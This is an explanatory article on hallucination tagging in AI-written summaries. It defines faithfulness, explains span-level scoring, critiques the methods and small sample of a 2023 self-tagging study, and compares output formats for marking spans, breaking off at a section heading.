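# Can a language model find the hallucinations in its own summaries, and does explaining its tags help?

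## The task: tagging what the source does not support

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. One of its most common uses is summarising documents such as news articles, meeting minutes and patient records. The summaries nearly always read well, but some contain claims that are missing from the document or contradict it. Researchers call these claims hallucinations.

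Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, paid annotators to check 5,658 news summaries by six models from 2023. The annotators found at least one hallucination in about 30% of the summaries, ranging from 6% for GPT-3.5 to 65% for Mistral 7B. All six models are long out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to a summary written today. But hallucinations are still hard for readers to spot, because a hallucinated sentence looks just like the sentences around it.

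An obvious remedy is to ask the model to mark the doubtful parts of a summary. The model is told to tag every span (any continuous stretch of words or characters) that the document does not support, and sometimes to name the type of error. This is called self-tagging when the same model wrote the summary. Self-tagging needs no second system and at most one extra request, so it would be very useful if the tags were reliable. Experiments can test whether they are, and whether they improve when the model has to explain them, but the results are easy to misread without some definitions.

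### Unsupported and untrue

In an invented example, the source (the document being summarized) is a short news item reporting that the council met on Tuesday, approved 4 million pounds for road repairs and postponed a vote on the library. The summary reads, "On Tuesday the council approved 4 million pounds for road repairs and voted to close the library." The last five words are a hallucination, because the council held no vote on the library.

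Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary hallucinated if it contains a span that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. Later definitions are similar. For example, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, look for spans that the source contradicts or fails to substantiate. A summary is faithful to the degree that it contains only what its source supports. Omission is a separate fault, so a summary that left out the library altogether would be less informative but still perfectly faithful, and there would be no span to tag.

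A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is correct. One of the articles that Maynez and colleagues used reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it never gives the year of the election. A model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, as did the BBC journalist's own summary. The year is still a hallucination, because nobody could get it from the article. Conversely, if the news item about the council had the wrong sum for road repairs, a summary that repeated that sum would be faithful.

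Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add something true that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve the summary, although over 90% of the outside information their annotators found was wrong. Niu and colleagues count true additions as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong when they supply them from memory. They give these spans an extra label, "implicit_true", so that users with a laxer standard can filter them out. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) classes additions that a reader would accept or welcome as "benign" hallucinations. About 21% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet summaries in its collection contained one, but this is not a general rate, because the researchers deliberately picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

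The strict rule seems the better default for tagging. It counts any part of a summary that the source contradicts or does not support as a hallucination, even if that part is true, so a checker needs only the two texts to apply it. The prompt has to state whichever rule is used. A model that leaves "2016" untagged because the year is correct will score lower against strict human labels, for reasons unrelated to its ability to compare texts.

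When a model checks a summary against its source, it compares two texts that are both in its context. Recalling a fact from memory depends instead on what the model retained from training, which may be missing, outdated or wrong. Evidence about how well models assess their own knowledge therefore does not transfer directly to this task.

### Where the check takes place

There are four ways to run the check. They differ in the model's context, the text available to it when it produces the tags.

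| Set-up | In the context when the model tags | Self-tagging? |
|---|---|---|
| Same response | The source, the instructions and the summary the model has just written | Yes |
| Later turn of the same conversation | All of that, plus a new request to check the summary | Yes |
| Fresh session | The source and the summary, without the exchange that produced the summary | Yes |
| Different model | The source and the summary | No |

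The same-response set-up takes the least compute. Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used it in *Don't Believe Everything You Read*, where they asked models for a summary and its tags together, with and without a step-by-step explanation. Because the instruction to tag is already in the context while the model writes the summary, it can change the summary as well as the tags. In the other three set-ups, the summary already exists when the model is asked to check it, so a tester can use the same summary in all three.

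When a user asks for tags in a follow-up message, the model can see the whole earlier exchange, and some models also have access to their hidden reasoning from earlier turns. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, its GPT-5.6 models carry this reasoning into the next turn by default, while its earlier models drop it. Two testers who both asked in a follow-up message may therefore have run rather different checks.

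The argument for checking a text in a fresh session is that the conversation that produced it may bias the model towards approving it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that the same model had generated, after planting five errors in each. A fresh session had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100%, of 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.26), while a second review there did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Song left out one same-session run because its records could not be verified, and including it would have made the difference between the fresh session and the single review statistically significant. The task also differed from tagging a summary, because the reviewers had no source to compare the text with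 and the errors were planted rather than the model's own. To check a summary's faithfulness, a fresh session must include the source as well as the summary.

Most commonly, published tests have one model tag summaries written by another, though this is often not the point of the test. The summaries in RAGTruth come from six 2023 models, so a later paper's score for GPT-5 on them measures how well GPT-5 checks other models' text. That score is evidence about tagging in general, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would do as well on its own summaries.

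### Where the explanation goes

A model can produce only the tags. It can also write an explanation first, checking each claim in the summary against the source, and then tag the spans. It can tag first and justify the tags afterwards. Or it can be a reasoning model, which its developer has trained to produce a long chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in words) before every answer. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two. One prompt encouraged the model to reason about consistency with the source and then predict the spans, and the other told it to predict the spans with no intermediate text.

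The order of the tags and the explanation matters because nearly all language models write from left to right, so each token (a word or part of one) depends only on the tokens before it. Let x stand for the source, the summary and the instructions, t for the tags and e for the explanation. A model that tags first draws t from the distribution p(t | x) and then e from p(e | x, t), so the explanation cannot change the tags. A model that explains first draws e from p(e | x) and then t from p(t | x, e), so a good explanation can improve the tags and a bad one can make them worse.

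An experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) supports this for mathematical problems. When the reasoning came after the answer, models did about as well as with no reasoning. However, the request for an explanation appears in the prompt, before the tags, and might change how a model tags from the start. Any such effect would come from the request and would remain even if the output were cut off before the explanation. An explanation written after the tags can still help a person, who may find a stated reason quicker to check than a tag alone. It can also reveal a mistaken tag, but correcting it takes another round of tagging.

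Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested whether it matters if a model writes its justification or its verdict first. The model had to decide whether evidence in its prompt supported or refuted each of 500 real-world claims. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, was right 72.5% of the time with the justification first and 69.7% with the verdict first, a small difference from single runs. Qwen3-8B, with its built-in thinking switched on, scored 88.0% with the justification first and 89.5% with the verdict first. The order should matter less there, since the thinking comes before both. The paper focused on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that starts from a blanked-out text and can fill in positions in any order. It settled on its verdict within the first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first. The order of a diffusion model's text therefore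 doesn't show the order in which the model produced it.

Even in a left-to-right model, an explanation written before the tags can affect them but may not. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for a similar problem by cutting the reasoning short at various points and asking for the answer each time. If the answer stops changing well before the reasoning ends, the remaining steps probably did not affect it. The paper uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes two blunter interventions, which replace the reasoning with an ellipsis or insert a mistake that implies the opposite answer. Together with a comparison of accuracy with and without the reasoning, these show that models often reason after the fact on the tasks tested. A tagger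 could likewise choose the suspicious span at once and then write an explanation that leads up to it.

Built-in thinking also comes before the tags, so it could help in the same way as an explanation placed there, but the user has less control over it and can inspect less of it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, the model thinks before it responds and draws on that thinking for its answer. The user never receives the raw thinking, only a summary written by another model, and current models omit even the summary unless the request asks for it. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning. A user therefore cannot confirm that the model checked each claim in the text it was tagging, and a Claude model may skip thinking altogether on requests it treats as simple.

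This also makes it hard to get tags with no reasoning at all from the newest models. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that reject a request to turn thinking off, and OpenAI does the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing a plain tagging prompt with an "explain first" prompt on one of these models measures what a visible explanation adds to reasoning that the model may have already done. That may well be the practical question for a user of such a model, but experiments on older models answered a different one.

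### Scoring the tags

To score a set of tags, researchers compare them with reference labels, the spans that human annotators marked as unsupported. The comparison treats both as sets of positions in the summary. If T is the set of words that the model tagged and L the set of words that the annotators labelled, then

precision = |T ∩ L| / |T|

recall = |T ∩ L| / |L|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

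where the bars mean "the number of words in" and ∩ picks out the words that are in both sets. Precision is the share of the tagged text that is truly unsupported, recall is the share of the unsupported text that the model tagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low.

In the council summary, the reference label covers the five words "voted to close the library". If the model tags "On Tuesday" and "close the library", it also tags five words, three of which are in the reference label. Precision and recall are both 3/5, so F1 is 0.6.

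Plain accuracy, the share of words the model classified correctly, would be a bad substitute. The model got 13 of the summary's 17 words right, or 76%. A model that tagged nothing would have missed the hallucination, with zero recall and zero F1, but still got 12 words right, or 71%.

Niu and colleagues and most later users of their data count characters instead of words. With spaces included, the model tagged 27 characters, the label covers 26 and they share 17, which gives an F1 of 0.64. Some researchers instead use intersection over union, which divides the shared text by all the text covered by the tag, the label or both. Here that is three words out of seven, or 0.43. The same tags get a different score in each of the three calculations, so scores from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same measure.

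A set of tags can be more useful than an F1 of 0.6 suggests. Missing "voted to" would not harm the reader of the council summary, because anyone who looks up "close the library" in the source will find the error. The tag on "On Tuesday" wastes a few seconds of checking. Span scores also depend on exact boundaries, which are partly a matter of convention. In *Enoki*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) give an example where the source gives a mushroom's range as China and the answer gives it as "northern China". Their system tries to tag only the added detail, but an annotator who marked the whole phrase would not be obviously wrong. Dong and colleagues warn that for labels of only a few words, being off by one token can lower F1 from 1.0 to 0.2.

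A summary with no unsupported span needs its own scoring rule, because if the annotators labelled nothing and the model tagged nothing, both fractions become zero divided by zero. Researchers usually give a perfect score in this case. Su and colleagues and Dong and colleagues set the reward for such a response to 1 when they train their taggers, and *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) applies the same rule to intersection over union. If the model tags even one word of a clean summary, it scores 0 for that summary.

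The convention is reasonable for one summary but can mislead when someone averages over many. If 80 of 100 summaries are clean, a model that never tags anything scores 1 on those and 0 on the other 20, averaging 0.8. For their published results, Su and colleagues instead pool the text of all the summaries and compute precision and recall once. Leaving a clean summary untagged then adds nothing to a model's score, false tags on it still lower precision, and a model that never tags anything has a recall of zero.

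## The 2023 study that asked models to tag their own summaries

In December 2023 Vakharia and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had models summarise conversations and tag the hallucinations in their summaries in the same response, with or without explaining the tags. The study does not show whether the models tagged their own hallucinations accurately, because the researchers scored the summaries but not those tags. They did score tags in a separate experiment, in which GPT-4 checked summaries by older models, but the published scores are based on only 12 summaries.

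### The labelled summaries

The conversations come from SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 chats that linguists wrote in the style of their own messages and then summarised. The linguists' summaries contain no hallucinations, so the researchers needed flawed ones. They turned to ConFiT, an earlier project on factual errors in dialogue summaries, and took summaries written by three older models (BART, Pegasus and T5) and a retrained version of each. ConFiT had recorded only which types of error each summary contained, so six annotators went through 600 summaries and labelled every token, meaning every word and punctuation mark, plus a marker at the end of the summary.

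| Tag | Meaning | Example | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Wrong person or pronoun | Darlene asked Mohit, when Mohit asked Darlene | 212 |
| OB | Wrong object | Tara raised her spoon, when she raised her glass | 25 |
| C | Wrong circumstance, such as a date or place | 1767 for 1776 | 131 |
| N | Other errors, such as a wrong tense | The children went, when they will go | 124 |
| M | Missing information (end marker only) | | 386 |
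| O | Not hallucinated | | 10,930 |

The paper lists 10,930 tokens in total, 92.6% of them faithful. Its percentages fit the error counts only if 10,930 is the number of faithful tokens and the total is 11,808.

The most common error label, M, marks an omission rather than an unsupported span. The other error labels cover 492 tokens, about 4% of the total. The researchers still count M with the other errors when they score a tagger.

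The annotators also tended to mark only the words that had to change to correct the summary. One of the worked examples in an early tagging prompt shows this. The prompt is in *capstone fromgpt without gold all*, one of several files that Joshi, a co-author of the study, posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In the example, Ernest tells Mike that someone has crashed into a red Honda like his, but Mike's car is safe in a garage. In the summary, Mike's car is damaged beyond repair in the collision. The labels are W for "Mike's", C for "beyond repair" and O for the other words. A model could reasonably tag the whole false statement, but most of its tags would then count as mistakes.

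### Writing and tagging in one response

For the self-tagging experiment, the researchers started from a plain prompt that asked for a summary of "exactly 10 to 15 words". They ran it with no example (zero-shot) and with one example (one-shot). The tagging prompt asked for a summary of the same length with a tag on each token. It listed the six tags and included a worked example.

In that example, Hannah asks Amanda for Betty's number. Amanda can't find it and suggests asking Larry, who has called Betty before. Hannah hardly knows Larry and would rather Amanda texted him, but Amanda tells her to do it herself and Hannah reluctantly agrees. The example summary is mostly right but ends with "Amanda will text Larry." The explanation begins with "Let's think step by step", goes through the conversation, and identifies that last sentence as wrong. "Amanda" should be "Hannah", so the error is a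 wrong reference (W).

The model then received a new conversation, followed by headings for its summary, its tags and its explanation, in that order. A second version of the prompt left out the explanation. The researchers used both versions with GPT-4 and Llama 2, and reported these scores:

| Prompt | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only, no example | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
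| Summary only, one example | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Summary and tags, one example | 0.469 | 0.184 | 0.359 |
| Summary, tags and explanation, one example | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The researchers do not name the model behind these four rows or give the number of summaries. They list Llama 2's scores separately (0.40 on ROUGE-1, both before and after extra training), so the rows are probably GPT-4's.

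### What ROUGE measures

ROUGE measures how much a model's summary overlaps with one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is usually an F1, which combines precision and recall. For ROUGE-1, precision is the fraction of the model's words that also occur in the human summary, and recall is the fraction of the human summary's words that also occur in the model's.

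The council summary shows how little ROUGE-1 has to do with faithfulness. Suppose a person summarised the news item as "On Tuesday the council approved 4 million pounds for road repairs and put off a decision on the library." The model's summary wrongly says the council voted to close the library, but 14 of its 17 words match words in the person's 19-word summary. Precision is 14/17, recall is 14/19 and ROUGE-1 is 0.78. A second model writes, "Councillors backed a 4 million pound road repair budget but delayed the library decision." This summary is faithful, but only seven of its 14 words match exactly, so it scores 0.42.

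In their introduction, Vakharia and colleagues cite Maynez and colleagues' finding that measures such as ROUGE do not track faithfulness. So a rise in ROUGE-1 from 0.40 to 0.469 means that the summaries came closer to the human wording, but not necessarily that they contained fewer hallucinations.

The ROUGE scores do not depend on the tags. The same summaries would have received the same scores if the model had tagged every word as faithful or placed its tags at random. To score the tags, the researchers would have needed people to label the unsupported spans in the models' new summaries, but they had labels only for the old ones by BART, Pegasus and T5. Such labels are feasible to collect. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), by Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, used human annotators to identify inconsistent spans in dialogue summaries by GPT-4.

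The researchers also don't report how accurate the tags were in the study's third experiment, in which they gave BART a second output layer to tag each word as the model generates it. They planned to check 10% of the tags by hand, but they give only ROUGE scores. They present one of the model's summaries as richer in facts than the human one, although it has a speaker going along to an animal shelter on an afternoon when, in the dialogue, that speaker expects to be busy.

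### What the order of the output rules out

The tagging prompt asks for the summary first, then the tags, then the explanation. A left-to-right model that follows this order finishes the summary before it writes the first tag, and the prompt did not ask for a revision. The ROUGE gain therefore could not have come from the model noticing its mistakes while tagging and improving the summary, though that is the most natural interpretation.

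The model wrote its summary before it did any hallucination detection, so only the prompt, which included a list of error types and a worked example, could have improved the summary. The researchers conclude instead that building hallucination detection "into the thought process of the LLM" improves its summaries.

The order also affects the comparison between the last two rows of scores. The researchers report that asking for an explanation brought no significant improvement, but there was little reason to expect one, because the template put the explanation too late to influence either the summary or the tags. For the same reason, even scores for the tags would not have shown whether reasoning helps a model to tag.

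### Other causes of the ROUGE gain

The tagging prompt differs from the plain one in several ways, any of which could have raised the score. One difference is that it includes an example. An ordinary example raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.39 to 0.40, so just any example probably wouldn't have produced the gain. But the tagging prompt's example contains a mistake and its correction, and the mistake is common in summaries of conversations, where it is easy to mix up who agreed to do what.

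Summary length could also explain the result. The example summary about Hannah and Amanda is 20 words long, although the prompt sets a limit of 15. The human summaries in SAMSum mostly have between ten and twenty words. If the model followed the example instead of the instruction, it would have written longer summaries, which tend to share more words with the human ones. The definition of the M tag also encourages longer summaries, because it makes leaving something out a fault. The researchers do not report how long the model's summaries were.

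It is harder to tell whether these differences are due to chance without knowing the number of summaries. Adding an ordinary example lowered ROUGE-2 from 0.15 to 0.13, which suggests that changes of about 0.02 mean little. The gain of nearly 0.07 in ROUGE-1 is probably too large to be chance, but the difference of 0.009 between the versions with and without an explanation could be.

Testing a prompt with the same example and list of errors, but no request for tags, would have shown whether the tagging mattered. If that prompt worked as well, users could just warn the model about typical errors and skip the tags.

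The paper's results don't fully support its conclusion that both GPT-4 and Llama 2 write better summaries when they have to detect and explain hallucinations. Adding the explanation made no measurable difference, and the paper reports no tagging scores for Llama 2.

### GPT-4 as a checker of other models' summaries

In the separate test, GPT-4 received a conversation and a finished summary by one of the older models, and the researchers compared its tags with the annotators' labels. The test therefore measures how well GPT-4 tags another model's summaries rather than its own.

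They went through at least nine prompts. The first had GPT-4 return only a string of tags, but it often returned the wrong number, so only about 10% of its answers could be scored. Prompt 2 had the model write each tag next to its word, which solved that problem and gave an F1 of 0.36. Prompt 3 added better examples with human-written explanations, and split the task into tagging the words and then looking for missing information. Prompt 6 added a description of each tag and reworded the explanations. Prompt 8 removed the explanations, and Prompt 9 made the descriptions more precise. By Prompt 9, F1 had reached 0.71.

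The paper does not give the size of the test, but a reader can work it out. The smallest numbers that fit all five published GPT-4 rows are 11 error labels among 196 tokens. Joshi's files confirm this for three of the prompts. Counting the tags in *capstone fromgpt without gold v6*, *capstone fromgpt without gold v8* and *capstone fromgpt without gold v9* reproduces the published scores for Prompts 6, 8 and 9. The counts in this table come from that arithmetic and do not appear in the paper, which reports only the scores:

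| Prompt | Explanations | Labels found, of 11 | False tags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 6 | 16 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Yes | 11 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 6 | Yes | 9 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 8 | No | 7 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 9 | No | 10 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The files contain 12 summaries of just two conversations. In one, Gloria gives Emma advice about an exam, and in the other, Jack and May agree to go for cocktails. Eight of the 11 labels are M, for missing information. Only three mark unsupported words, all of them in summaries of the exam conversation. Two summaries wrongly describe Gloria, rather than Emma, as planning to read the old exam texts, and one describes a four-hour exam as an exam "in 4 hours".

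So many of the labels are omissions that a tagger can score well without finding a single hallucination. If it put M at the end of all 12 summaries and never tagged a word, it would find 8 of the 11 labels with 4 false tags, for an F1 of 0.696. That is higher than GPT-4 scored with Prompt 6 or Prompt 8. The paper reports the same 0.696 for BigBird, a smaller model that the researchers trained on their labelled summaries. They note that BigBird learned no pattern for any tag except O and M.

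GPT-4 looks much weaker on the three unsupported words alone. With Prompt 6, it found one of them and wrongly tagged eight other tokens. With Prompt 8, it found none and wrongly tagged three. With Prompt 9, the best prompt, it found two and wrongly tagged four. Three words are far too few to estimate how well GPT-4 finds hallucinations, but the F1 of 0.71 shouldn't be quoted as its accuracy at that task.

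The 0.71 is probably too high, even as a combined score. Joshi's files for versions 3 to 9 each have 12 rows, and those for versions 5, 6, 8 and 9 contain the same 12 summaries. The researchers seem to have revised the prompts while checking results on the same summaries they later reported. The prompts may therefore suit these two conversations better than others, which could explain some of the rise from 0.36 to 0.71.

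### Whether the explanations misled GPT-4

Prompts 6 and 8 come closest to testing explanations. With Prompt 6, GPT-4 wrote its explanation before the tags, so the explanation could have influenced them, unlike in the self-tagging experiment. When the researchers removed the explanations, F1 rose from 0.5625 to 0.583. They conclude that explanations "often misled the model" and that detailed descriptions of the tags were more useful.

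A difference of 0.02 on 11 labels cannot support that claim. GPT-4 found 9 of the 11 labels with explanations and 7 without. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind a small sample, is about 0.52 to 0.95 with explanations and 0.35 to 0.85 without. These intervals are wide and overlap, and they should be wider still, because the formula assumes independent cases and the labels come from repeated summaries of two conversations.

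GPT-4 found more of the annotators' labels when it explained its tags, but its F1 was lower because only 9 of its 21 tags were correct, compared with 7 of 13 without explanations. Seven of the 12 false tags with explanations (Prompt 6) fall on one clause, "Gloria is preparing for the exam", including its full stop. GPT-4 reasoned that Gloria was explaining the exam to Emma, not preparing for it herself, and tagged the whole clause as a circumstantial error. The annotators left it untagged. GPT-4's reading is better supported, since nothing in the conversation shows Gloria preparing. If the annotators had given the whole clause the same label as GPT-4, F1 would have been 0.82 with explanations and 0.58 without.

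The result also depends on how tags are counted. The published scores count each token separately, so a wrongly tagged seven-token clause counts as seven errors. If each unbroken run of the same tag counts once, F1 is 0.69 with explanations and 0.61 without, which reverses the published ranking of the two prompts.

Explanations seemed to make GPT-4 tag whole clauses, which lowers its score because the annotators tagged word by word. The tendency is stronger in *capstone fromgpt without gold v5*, a run with explanations that the paper leaves out of its results. One summary in that run says of Gloria, "She will read all the texts from previous years." The annotators labelled only "She". GPT-4 correctly explained that Gloria was not going to read the texts, but it got no credit because it tagged the entire sentence and chose a different error type.

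In one case, the explanation may have made the tagging worse. For the summary with the exam "in 4 hours", GPT-4 with Prompt 6 began by describing the conversation in nearly the same words as the summary, then approved all 44 tokens at once. It had apparently compared the summary with its own paraphrase of the summary. Without the explanation, it tagged "has", three words before the actual error. That tag is wrong by the annotators' labels, but it would have sent a reader to the right sentence.

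Prompt 8 also required some explanation. GPT-4 still had to write a sentence about missing information before judging whether anything was missing, and eight of the 11 labels concern that judgment. For those eight, the comparison is between a long explanation and a short one.

The sentence after the tags sometimes revealed an error that the tags had missed. In one summary, Gloria is going to read all the old exam texts. With Prompt 8, GPT-4 tagged every word of it as faithful and then remarked that Emma would be reading them, not Gloria. The remark was correct, but GPT-4 had already written the tags and did not change them. Making the remark before tagging might have helped, but with Prompt 6, GPT-4 did make it first and still tagged "is" instead of "Gloria".

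Vakharia and colleagues also suggest that explanations make answers "more interpretable and, hence more reliable". This was a general expectation about chain-of-thought prompting, which they did not test. A readable explanation may help a person catch a mistake, as with the remark about Emma, but its readability does not make the tags more accurate. Someone who read GPT-4's confident approval of the exam "in 4 hours" could easily have trusted the summary more than it deserved. Only experiments with far more than 12 summaries can show whether explanations help or harm taggers in general.

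## Choosing how the model marks a span

A language model can refer to part of a text only by writing more text, and a program then has to work out which part the new text refers to. How often the program succeeds depends largely on the output format, which is why Vakharia and colleagues could score so few of the answers to their first prompt.

### Three formats and how they fail

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sort the formats in use into three families. Suppose another summary of the council news item reads, "The council approved 4 million pounds for roads and 4 million pounds for the library." The source mentions money only for roads, so the second "4 million pounds" is a hallucination. A model could mark it in three ways:

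| Format | Output |
|---|---|
| Tagged copy | `The council approved 4 million pounds for roads and <error>4 million pounds</error> for the library.` |
| Positions | `[52:68]` (from character 52 up to, but not including, character 68, counting from 0) |
| Quoted list | `[{"text": "4 million pounds"}]` |

To make a tagged copy, the model has to reproduce the whole summary, and it may correct the text while copying. It could write "The council approved 4 million pounds for roads and postponed a vote on the library", with no tag. A program that only collects tags would then report that the summary is faithful. To catch the change, the program has to strip out any tags and compare the copy with the original.

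This silent correction matters most when the text contains the errors one is looking for, because a hallucination gives the model a reason to change the very words it should tag, and the source in its context supplies the right wording. Tidying a comma in a faithful sentence does little harm. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, saw something similar when models turned data into sentences. In one item they had changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value. The overall effect was small, though, with falsified data lowering faithfulness by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

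Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, found that 34.6% of tagged copies differed from the original. That average includes a very small model that often stopped early on long passages, so it does not measure how often models silently correct the text. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that even frontier models miscopy long, repetitive strings of 0s and 1s. Summaries are rarely repetitive, however. None of these experiments measured how often a model corrects a hallucination while copying a summary.

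A program also needs a rule for copies that don't match the original text. Štulc and Drchal gave them no credit, while Semin and colleagues searched for the tagged words near their expected position. Gemma 4 31B scored an F1 of 0.36 on learners' essays under the strict rule and 0.53 under the lenient one. The prompts also differed, but the rule probably explains much of the gap. When checking a summary, the program should show the reader any difference between the copy and the original, because the model may have corrected an error there.

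Character positions fail because models are bad at counting. They read text as tokens and have no direct access to character numbers. A miscount would be obvious if the model answered `[42:58]`, which marks "roads and 4 mill". But if it answered `[21:37]`, it would mark the first "4 million pounds", which is supported, and the output would not look wrong.

The quoted list has the same problem with repeated phrases. "4 million pounds" occurs twice in the summary, so a program that takes the first match would tag the money for roads, but it can detect the repetition by counting the matches. A quote can also have no match if the model changed the text when copying it. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, quoted "Saint-Gaudens" from a text that had spaces around the hyphen. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) reports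 that models often failed to copy evidence word for word.

Some researchers discard quotes that they cannot find in the text being checked, as in *LEMON* (2026), where a model labelled hallucinations in summaries and other texts. This is risky when checking summaries, because the model may correct a hallucination while quoting it, and the program would then discard a real finding.

If a phrase appears more than once, the model can specify which occurrence to mark, although that again requires counting. It can also quote a few neighbouring words. Štulc and Drchal asked for four to eight words of context in most of their tests. The program could not find 8.5% of the spans overall, and 22.4% of those in long legal passages, because the model had miscopied the context.

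### Which format scored best

Semin and colleagues compared the formats on four tasks: finding names in texts in 13 languages, grammar errors in learners' essays, errors in machine translations, and word patterns in random sequences of English words. None of the four is summary checking. They ran four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and also GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Its F1 scores, which give credit only for tags of the right category, were:

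| Format | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Word patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged copy | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Positions | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Positions, with each word's position shown in the input | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Quoted list | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Quoted list with occurrence numbers | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Across all the models, the tagged copy gave the most consistent results, and unaided positions did badly everywhere. Occurrence numbers helped greatly on the word-pattern task, which was designed to contain many repeats, but made little difference on names and translation errors. The quoted list was at a disadvantage on grammar errors because some of them are missing words, which a model cannot quote. The researchers had the model quote the word before the gap instead.

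The translation task is the closest to summary checking, because in both the model compares one text with another. On that task, every format except unaided positions scored about the same. This suggests that a summary checker's accuracy depends more on which spans the model chooses than on how it marks them, provided the program can locate the marks. When errors are few, a quoted list is shorter than a tagged copy, though not by much for a one-paragraph summary.

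The researchers also switched reasoning on for one model, Qwen3-8B. Its F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.70 when it marked names by giving their positions, and from 0.40 to 0.89 when it marked word patterns in a tagged copy of the text. Reasoning let the model count, sometimes by numbering every character in the text. On a few inputs, this used up the limit of 16,384 tokens before the model answered. On translation errors, reasoning did not improve results with either tagged copies or quoted lists.

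### Forcing the quotes to match

LogitMatch, a method that Semin and colleagues introduce, makes it impossible for the model to misquote. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the software picks the next token on the basis of those scores. LogitMatch restricts the choice while the model is writing a quote:

1. The model writes freely until it opens the field for the quoted text.
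2. The software blocks every token that does not occur in the input text. The model picks the first token of its quote from those that remain.
3. The model can then either continue with whatever comes next in the input or close the quote.
4. When the quote closes, the model writes freely again until it opens another.

A model quoting from the council summary could not write "postponed", because the summary does not contain that word. The software also has to allow for different ways of splitting a word into tokens. If the input has "Hello" as one token, the model may still begin with "Hel", so the software allows any token that matches the start of the remaining text. For summary checking, the software would have to permit only text from the summary, because otherwise the model could quote the source.

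With LogitMatch, Qwen3-8B's F1 on grammar errors rose from 0.12 to 0.17, while its scores for names and translation errors barely changed. The method cannot tell two identical phrases apart, and it works only when the user can change how tokens are scored, which rules out models that return only text, such as GPT-5-mini.

Štulc and Drchal apply a similar constraint to tagged copies. The model can only continue the original text or write a tag, so it cannot correct anything, and a program can find the words it marked. Only 56 of 255,312 outputs failed, all because the model never finished its reasoning or its answer. Yet on four of the six datasets, the constrained copies were less accurate on average than quotes with context, largely because the models tagged too much.

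### Words, sentences or claims

A prompt also has to specify how much text the model should mark, and researchers give opposite instructions. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, told models to mark the longest continuous span, meaning the whole fact instead of a single word. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, asked for spans as short as possible. Human annotators vary too, and Rykov and colleagues note that they often mark a phrase that contains the error instead of the error itself. If a model will be scored against existing labels, its instruction therefore needs to match how the annotators worked.

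Tagging whole sentences avoids most disagreements about where a span starts and ends. Huang and Lane scored GPT-5-mini on both spans and sentences in three collections of summaries. Its F1 rose from 0.54 for spans to 0.57 for sentences on RAGTruth, and from 0.39 to 0.49 on FaithBench. On the third collection it rose from 0.51 to 0.89, but those summaries average only about 20 words and 91% of them contain a hallucination, so a checker that tagged every sentence would also do well. The drawback of tagging sentences is that a reader has to search a long sentence for one wrong date.

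The model can also split the summary into single claims and judge each one. The council summary contains two claims, that the council approved 4 million pounds for roads and that it approved 4 million pounds for the library. Judging them separately makes it harder for the model to skip part of a sentence. But a claim is not always a continuous stretch of text. The false claim shares the words "The council approved" with the true one, so a program that highlights errors needs a further step to map the claim back to the summary.

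Marking a short phrase inside a numbered sentence seems the best compromise when a person will look up each tag in the source. The sentence number still leads them to the right place even if it's debatable where the phrase starts or ends.

### One tag or several

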